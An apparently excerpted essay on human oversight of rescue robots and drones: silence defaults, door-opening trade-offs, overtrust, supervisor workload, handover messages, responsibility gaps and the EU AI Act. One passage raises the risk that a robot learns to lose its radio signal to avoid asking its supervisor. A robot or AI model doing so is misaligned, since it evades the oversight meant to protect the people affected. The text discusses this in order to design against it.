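|---|---|---|---|
| Probably inside the current search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| More remote | 26% | 30% | 44% |

These figures come from invented or adapted searches for ten missing people, and were calculated before the program took the clue into account. When it did, it approved many more plans near the clue. That makes sense if the clue is real, since a child's red mitten is good evidence that the child came that way. But the program updates its map only if the language model has classified the clue as relevant, so the check relies partly on the model it is supposed to be checking.

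When no location on its map stands out, the program loosens its thresholds both for sending a plan to an operator and for approving one automatically. Operators see more of the doubtful plans, but a plan they would have reviewed when the map was clear may go ahead without review. This is sensible for a search, where trying an unlikely patch of forest uses only some battery. Designers should not copy it for decisions such as opening a door that may have a fire behind it, where more uncertainty should lead to more questions.

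A robot also can't ask about something it has failed to recognise. The language model correctly dismissed all ten irrelevant clues, but it missed 3 of the 50 relevant ones. In one search it did not identify campfire smoke as relevant, and in another a bird flew in front of the clue. The system lists rejected clues for the operator to review if there is time.

Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues tested decisions using written scenarios with pictures, because a full simulated mission can take over an hour. They plan to try the system on real drones. No field results for either system seem to have appeared by December 2026.

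### When nobody answers

A robot's default on silence is what it does if the supervisor doesn't answer in time. A drone in the follow-up system continues its current task while it waits for an operator, but a robot could also hold its position, retreat or act on its own judgment. Designers can't assume silence will be rare. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment from the CURSE'26* (2026), about an exercise that trained 23 drone teams from two US states, found that teams need computers on site because wireless uploads are a barrier. It also calls human oversight "absolutely critical", but operators can't easily provide it when the link fails.

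If the supervisor doesn't answer but the link is working, the supervisor is probably busy and may still reply, so the robot should usually wait or do something useful nearby. If the link is dead, no answer will come until someone repairs it or the robot moves.

Holding position is the safest choice when moving is dangerous, for example on a floor that may collapse. At the door, a robot that stays put can keep measuring the temperature and warn people away. But a ground robot may block a corridor a crew needs, and a hovering drone will run out of battery. Holding also doesn't help the two people inside unless contact returns.

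A robot waiting four minutes for an answer makes better use of the time by searching elsewhere than by standing still. If it can check two more rooms and be back when the answer arrives, it has lost nothing. But it may move out of radio range and miss the answer, or be ten minutes away when it comes. Searching elsewhere is therefore a better default for drones, which can return quickly, than for a tracked robot climbing over rubble.

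A robot without a signal can still get an answer by retreating to a place that has one. If the trip takes two minutes each way and the supervisor takes the usual four minutes to reply, the robot is back at the door after eight minutes. The table compares this with opening the door at once. In the right-hand column, the robot has found that the door is cool, which lowers the chance of fire to 0.1.

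| Choice with a dead radio | Chance of fire 0.3 | Chance of fire 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Open at once | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Drive back and ask a supervisor who is always right | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Drive back and ask one who is right 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0.48 |

At the original estimate, retreating to ask saves more lives than opening the door, though only slightly more with the less reliable supervisor. Retreating also lets the robot bring back its map and report that two people are probably inside. But the people behind the door may hear their rescuer drive away, so the robot should tell them it is going for help.

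The case for acting is strongest in the right-hand column, where the chance of fire is 0.1. There, opening the door at once saves more lives than making the trip to ask, even if the supervisor is never wrong. This supports the repaired rule D2, under which a robot may open a marked door if the radio is dead and the door is cool. But if the fire is further inside and the true chance is still 0.3, the robot should have gone back to ask.

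Letting a robot act when it gets no reply also reopens the loophole in D2, where a robot learns to lose its signal so that it doesn't have to ask. Designers can reduce the risk by allowing action only under conditions that the robot can't bring about, such as a cool door, and by recording every attempt to make contact.

For most restrictions that protect other people, a robot that loses contact should leave the restriction in place and either go back for an answer or search nearby. It should override the restriction on its own only where the fire service has approved that exception in advance. Its supervisor also needs to know before the mission starts what the robot will do if it loses contact. A commander who knows the robot will have left a marked door shut can send a crew there, but if the robot might have opened it, the crew could walk up a stairwell full of smoke.

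## Whether the supervisor can really decide

Designers usually give a person the last word on matters of life and death. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, trace this practice to legal, safety and moral reasons, and question why the human decision should be the final one. At the door, asking helps only if the supervisor can tell a dangerous door from a safe one. Suppose instead that the supervisor approves every request after four minutes. The robot then opens every door, as it would have done alone, but later:

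0.7 × 1.2 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.67 − 0.60 = 0.07 lives

Opening at once is worth 0.24 lives per door, so this supervisor makes the result worse by 0.17. Quicker approval wouldn't solve the problem, because even approving every request instantly could only match the 0.24. A supervisor who refuses every request does worse still, scoring 0.

If a supervisor approves every safe door, asking them becomes worthwhile once they also stop the robot from opening about 28% of the doors with a fire behind them. A fire service could check its records for long runs of approvals, which may mean that the supervisor is approving dangerous doors. If three in ten requests concern a real fire, a supervisor who always decided correctly would approve ten in a row only about 3% of the time. A long run could also mean that the robot is asking about too many safe doors.

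### Trusting the robot too much

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and ignore evidence against it. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which people kept some trust in an AI teammate after it made an unethical recommendation they disagreed with. At the door, a supervisor with this bias might hear a crew mention smoke on that floor and still approve the robot's request to open it.

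*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on trusting robots in an emergency, which used a staged fire. A robot controlled by a hidden researcher led volunteers to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter told them it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

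Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that all the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed before. The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had already failed. Volunteers questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the fire, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The study had 42 volunteers in all, mostly college students.

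Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable, because the exit was real and a building's emergency robot might well have information about where the fire is. The dark room is stronger evidence of overtrust, because people could see that it was a bad way out.

In the same team's earlier tests in virtual environments, people did not follow a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) suggests that real danger may make people trust a robot more, perhaps because they shift responsibility for the decision onto it. But danger doesn't always have this effect. In the only other evacuation experiment with a physical robot that Wagner knew of, the robot influenced about 12% of the evacuees (*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, 2021). In a later virtual experiment, a robot that led people to the exit persuaded significantly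 more of them than a chain of robots that each pointed the way. Wagner, who worked on the staged fire, warns that laboratory results may not carry over to real emergencies.

These experiments tested evacuees rather than supervisors. A supervisor works away from the smoke, and a fire service can train them to expect mistakes. But a supervisor may know only what the robot sends about the door, whereas an evacuee can look into a dark room. The results apply most directly to the four people on the stairs, who may well obey the robot's loudspeaker instructions even if these send them the wrong way. The robot's designers should therefore check those instructions as carefully as its decisions about doors.

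### Search dogs and their handlers

People can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a partner that is right. Search-dog handlers supervise a partner that detects things they can't but often doesn't understand the wider situation. Mott and Williams, in *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search*, interviewed three handlers from volunteer teams in the American West. One of them, whom they call David, recalled his first mission, to find two hikers who had climbed the wrong mountain. His dog tried to lead him up a neighbouring peak, where the men were. The people running the search insisted that the team stay in its assigned area, and David didn't argue. The men later got home on their own.

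The dog had better information than the people restricting it to the assigned area. David knew that conditions favoured the dog's nose, but he was new and did not press the point. Another handler, "Paul", said that when his team fails to find someone, nine times out of ten it is because the handler didn't trust the dog. That is one man's impression, and handlers probably remember the searches where the dog was right better than those where it was wrong. But it suggests that a supervisor can lose lives by overruling too readily as well as by approving everything.

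Good search-dog handlers let the dog lead when the air is cool and moist, and rely on it less on hot, dry days, when scent rises out of reach. They take over when there is something the dog doesn't understand, such as lightning, helicopters or a change in the team's plan. A robot's supervisor needs similar knowledge, for example that a door can feel cool even if there is a fire further inside. Without it, people tend to guess. Battistuzzi and colleagues describe research with firefighters which found that people involved in rescue generally can't judge what rescue robots can do, and may expect too much or too little of them.

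Handlers build this judgment through double-blind exercises, in which neither the handler nor the person running the test knows where the missing person is, so neither can give the answer away by a glance or a change of tone. A fire service could run a similar exercise in which a third person lights fires behind some doors and the supervisor decides, from the robot's messages alone, whether the robot should open each one. After enough trials, the service would know how many dangerous doors each supervisor keeps the robot from opening and how many safe ones they wrongly refuse.

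### Advice, shared work and autonomy

A supervisor might decide better if the work were divided differently. Van den Bosch and colleagues tested this with 21 people who had no medical training. Each played a doctor in a simulated pandemic and had to send 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were six ward beds and only three intensive-care beds, too few for the severely ill patients. The experiment took place in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would have to make such choices.

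Everyone first worked alone and then, in random order, with a program in three different roles.

| Program's role | Who decides | Decisions that followed the guidelines | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives facts and advice | The person | More than working alone | More than working alone |
| Takes the patients it is given | Each decides on their own patients | More than working alone, and the most overall | More than working alone |
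| Sorts all patients, using instructions given beforehand | The program | No clear difference | No clear difference |

One medical expert judged that only 54% of decisions across all conditions followed the guidelines. This was partly because there weren't enough beds to follow them every time. Participants also broke the guidelines deliberately. Some put a severely ill but fit patient on the ward to keep an intensive-care bed free for someone worse off who might arrive later.

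Participants rated their own control about equally in all four conditions and were about as content with the program's decisions as with their own. They also felt less moral strain when the program decided for them. A supervisor who feels comfortable may therefore have stopped deciding, and asking supervisors whether they feel in control is a poor way to find out whether they are.

The results favour advice or shared work over full autonomy, but the experiment had several weaknesses. Everyone worked alone first, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice. A simplified health model determined which patients survived, and the researchers don't claim it is medically valid. The program may also have done badly for reasons unrelated to autonomy. It used a profile of each participant's moral values, but those values had no measurable link to the participant's own decisions, and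 the researchers think their method of collecting them was unsuitable. The program also couldn't adapt when a participant began saving beds for later patients. A modern program that planned ahead might close much of the gap between full autonomy and the other two arrangements.

If a rescue robot and its supervisor shared decisions, the robot would choose which of two similar rooms to search, and the supervisor would decide what to do about marked doors. The robot could appropriately give advice about the doors, provided that the supervisor has enough time to question it.

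### One supervisor, many robots

A supervisor rarely has only one robot to watch. Longo, a researcher at Tilburg University, examines this problem in a review of the ethics of drone swarms in crisis response. He wrote it for a Dutch project that develops such swarms for soldiers and rescuers. He points to a long-standing finding that automation can add to people's mental work, because someone still has to watch the machines, interpret their output and notice when they fail. He doesn't measure how many robots one person can handle, but the door case gives a rough idea.

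Suppose that each robot asks about a door every 30 minutes on average, at random times, and that each request takes up four minutes of the supervisor's attention. The robots keep searching while they wait, so new requests keep coming. If ρ is the share of the supervisor's time that the requests fill, a standard formula for queues gives:

Average minutes until an answer = 4 + 4ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ))

| Robots | Share of the supervisor's time | Average minutes until an answer |
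|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 40% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 67% | 8 |
| 6 | 80% | 12 |
| 7 | 93% | 32 |

If the supervisor is always right, asking is worthwhile when the answer takes less than about 14 minutes, so one person could handle six robots. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, the limit is about nine minutes, or five robots. With eight robots, requests arrive faster than one person can answer them, and the queue keeps growing. As robots are added, the delay rises slowly at first and then very fast, so a team that copes well with five robots may be unprepared for seven.

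A supervisor who falls behind will be tempted to approve requests after a glance. If this cuts each answer to one minute but the supervisor misses every fire, asking is worth 0.20 lives, which is still less than the robot would have saved by opening the door without asking. Adding a second supervisor or letting the robots decide more of the easy cases would be better.

Some researchers hope to manage the operator's load automatically, using sensors that track brain activity, heartbeat, breathing or eye movements. The system would take over some tasks when the operator seemed overloaded. Longo sees several dangers in this. The operator may not know why a decision has disappeared from the screen and, with less practice, may misjudge the hard cases that remain. A system designed around typical brains may misread a neurodivergent operator. An employer could also use the data to decide whom to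 promote or discipline.

Distance also does not necessarily protect operators from the emotional weight of their decisions. According to Longo, research has found that remote drone pilots can feel closer to the people they see on screen, while being unable to help them directly. Some feel remorse even when they broke no rule. A supervisor who has left a door shut on two people may therefore need support afterwards, even if the decision was right.

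### What the robot should tell its supervisor

The information in a handover can affect whether people use their authority. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, asked 72 people to supervise two simulated firefighting robots, one after the other, in burning buildings with 14 offices each. Before each major decision, the robot scored how morally sensitive it was, from 0 to 6. It used formulas that the researchers had built from firefighters' advice and a survey of 54 people. For sending a firefighter in to rescue someone, the score started at 6.47 and changed as follows:

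- it fell by 0.05 for each minute left before the building might collapse
- it fell by 1.91 if the temperature was below the safety threshold
- it fell by 0.48 if the victim was close to the source of the fire

With 30 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the fire, the score is 4.97. One robot passed decisions to the person when the score was above 3.5, so it would ask. The other robot's threshold was 5.0, so it would decide by itself. The person could always take a decision back from the robot or return it.

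One group of participants received only the basic facts and the score. A second group also learned how much each factor had contributed to the score, and a third learned the likely good and bad consequences of each option. The third group took decisions back from the robots more often, especially when the more independent robot had kept a highly sensitive decision. This doesn't show that they decided better, because most participants rescued everyone whichever explanation they received. The participants were also mostly university-educated people under 35, not fire officers.

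More worryingly, only 53% of participants noticed any difference between the robots, although one handed over 71% of its decisions and the other 19%. People who don't know how much a robot decides alone can hardly judge when to step in. A supervisor's screen should therefore show both the decisions the robot has made and those it has passed on.

Many existing safeguards give people much less to work with. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, write that they often block an unsafe action without offering a reason the user can understand or any way to override it. A good handover message names the rules in conflict, the reason for the restriction if the robot knows it, the evidence and how uncertain it is, the options, the time left, and what will happen if nobody answers. In the door case, it could read like this:

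| Part of the message | Text |
|---|---|
| Rules in conflict | Save as many people as possible / sign on door: "do not enter" |
| Reason for the restriction | Unknown. No name, date or hazard on the sign |
| Evidence | Two people probably inside, four on the stairs. Chance of fire about 3 in 10. No view past the door |
| Options | Open: saves about one more person if there is no fire, costs about two lives if there is. Leave shut: human crews reach the room later |
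| Time left | Opening helps less each minute. Without new information, it does more harm than good after about six minutes |
| If nobody answers | Door stays shut. Robot searches nearby and stays in radio range |
| Question | Has a crew found or put out a fire here? Who put up the sign? |

The question in the last row matters because the supervisor's main advantage is information that the robot lacks. A supervisor can answer "Approve opening?" with a quick yes, but to answer a question about the fire, they have to remember a fact, call a crew or admit that they don't know. If they don't know, they have no better basis for deciding than the robot, and the robot should not treat their approval as evidence that the door is safe.

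It is less clear whether the message should include a recommendation. Advice helped in the triage experiment, where the researchers had warned participants that it might be wrong. But a recommendation to open this door would hide how close the decision is, since raising the chance of fire from 0.3 to 0.4 would reverse the recommendation. The supervisor would learn more from seeing the estimate and the point at which the recommendation changes.

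More detail also takes longer to read. Each extra minute loses 0.042 lives on average, so to make up for that, a message that takes a minute longer has to help the supervisor stop at least another 7% of the dangerous door openings. Temperature readings and camera footage can go behind a button for anyone who wants to check them.

### Meaningful human control

A robot can wait for approval before every action and still not be under what researchers call "meaningful human control". In the most influential account, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, such control has two conditions. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for it.

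A robot that obeys the sign whether or not there is a fire fails the tracking condition, because its behaviour doesn't respond to the reason for the restriction. A robot that opens doors using a temperature threshold nobody in the fire service understands fails the tracing condition, even if a supervisor presses "approve" each time.

This account has the advantage of not requiring a person to approve every movement. A drone could map, navigate and search by itself while people decide on rescue priorities and acceptable risks. Van den Bosch and colleagues note that people can also keep some control over a robot that has no connection by defining beforehand when and how it may act. The repaired rule D2, which lets a robot open a cool door when the radio is dead, could therefore leave the robot under meaningful control if the service had tested the rule and understood its risks.

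Critics think the idea is too vague to test, because people can argue endlessly about what counts as an informed decision or proper training. Van den Bosch and colleagues try to make it measurable by asking whether people feel in control, whether decisions follow official guidelines, and whether they match the person's own values. Their experiment shows how hard this is. People's feeling of control barely changed when the program took over, and the measure of personal values didn't work. Checking decisions against the guidelines is more useful, but a team can follow the guidelines by luck.

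Longo objects that many accounts of control assume a person who always knows what is going on and can always intervene. Real operators can't do this. He would instead ask whether they can recognise good reasons, act on them within their role, and learn from how others later judge their decisions. Others add that people must be able to challenge the system. An operator might dispute a faulty reading, and the residents of a neighbourhood might ask why drones always search it last. There is no time for such challenges during a rescue, so they have to be made in drills and reviews.

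### Who takes the blame

Suppose that a robot opens a marked door and smoke kills two people on the stairs. Its designers met the specification, the fire service followed expert advice, and the supervisor approved what looked like a safe request. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later divided it into four:

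| Gap | What is missing | At the door |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves the blame | Everyone followed the rules they had |
| Moral accountability | Someone involved who can explain the decision | The supervisor can't say why the robot thought the door was safe |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body | The fire service has nothing to tell the families |
| Active responsibility | Someone able and motivated to prevent the harm | Testing the temperature threshold was nobody's job |

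There are good reasons to doubt that the gap is as new or as wide as this suggests. Organisations already divide decisions among many people. Longo cites research on military targeting, where no single person controls the whole process even without autonomous weapons. Often someone has also been careless, for example by choosing a threshold without testing it. And the law can make one party answer for another's acts. Gros and colleagues, writing about armed robots, propose that responsibility fall on the nearest person in the chain of command who decided on and authorised the deployment.

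Such a rule settles who is liable, but it can punish a commander for a fault nobody could have foreseen. It also leaves the families without an explanation and does nothing to prevent the next accident. Longo proposes assigning duties before anything goes wrong. Engineers would be responsible for showing uncertainty honestly, operators for monitoring and intervening, commanders for the mission's aims and acceptable risks, and the organisation for training and procedures. The gap in active responsibility is the easiest to close this way, because the service only has to name someone to test the threshold.

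When duties are unclear, the blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the reputation of the system and its makers by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, has argued that requiring a human in the loop can make things worse by encouraging people to approve decisions automatically while shifting responsibility to them.

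Longo follows this process in remote triage, where a system might show the operator one confidence score per casualty. The score can hide serious problems. In one test, heart rates measured from a drone were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall, and a third of the recordings failed. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the results. The log may record only that the operator approved a category, so investigators looking for a cause will find the operator's name. Saving the whole handover message would solve this, because it would preserve what the supervisor knew at the time. A better display alone wouldn't be enough if the log still left out the uncertainty.

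Supervisors can also use the idea of a crumple zone as an excuse. A supervisor who had a clear message and plenty of time, and approved it without reading, deserves some of the blame. Longo separates three kinds of failure, in which the person was overloaded or lacked the skill, knowingly broke a rule, or reasonably disagreed about what the rule should be. He also cites four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. A supervisor with seven robots in the queue and one score on the screen lacks at least the relevant information, and perhaps also the power to change the outcome, since approval after half an hour may come too late.

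### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

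The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set dispatch priorities, and systems that triage emergency patients. Software that decides which building a rescue team goes to next would probably count as a dispatch system, and a robot that ranks casualties for treatment would probably count as a triage system. But a robot that only decides whether to open a door fits neither description well, even though its decision may matter just as much. A separate route covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, and might include some of these robots. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

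None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Mills writes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that the duties themselves are unchanged and that other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only provide more time.

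Under the EU AI Act, organisations that substantially modify another company's AI system, or turn it to a high-risk use, take on a provider's duties, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. A fire service that bought an inspection robot and adapted it to rank casualties might therefore have to prove that its supervisors can oversee it effectively. The Act doesn't set a maximum number of robots per supervisor, so regulators and courts would have to decide when a queue of requests is too long for effective oversight.
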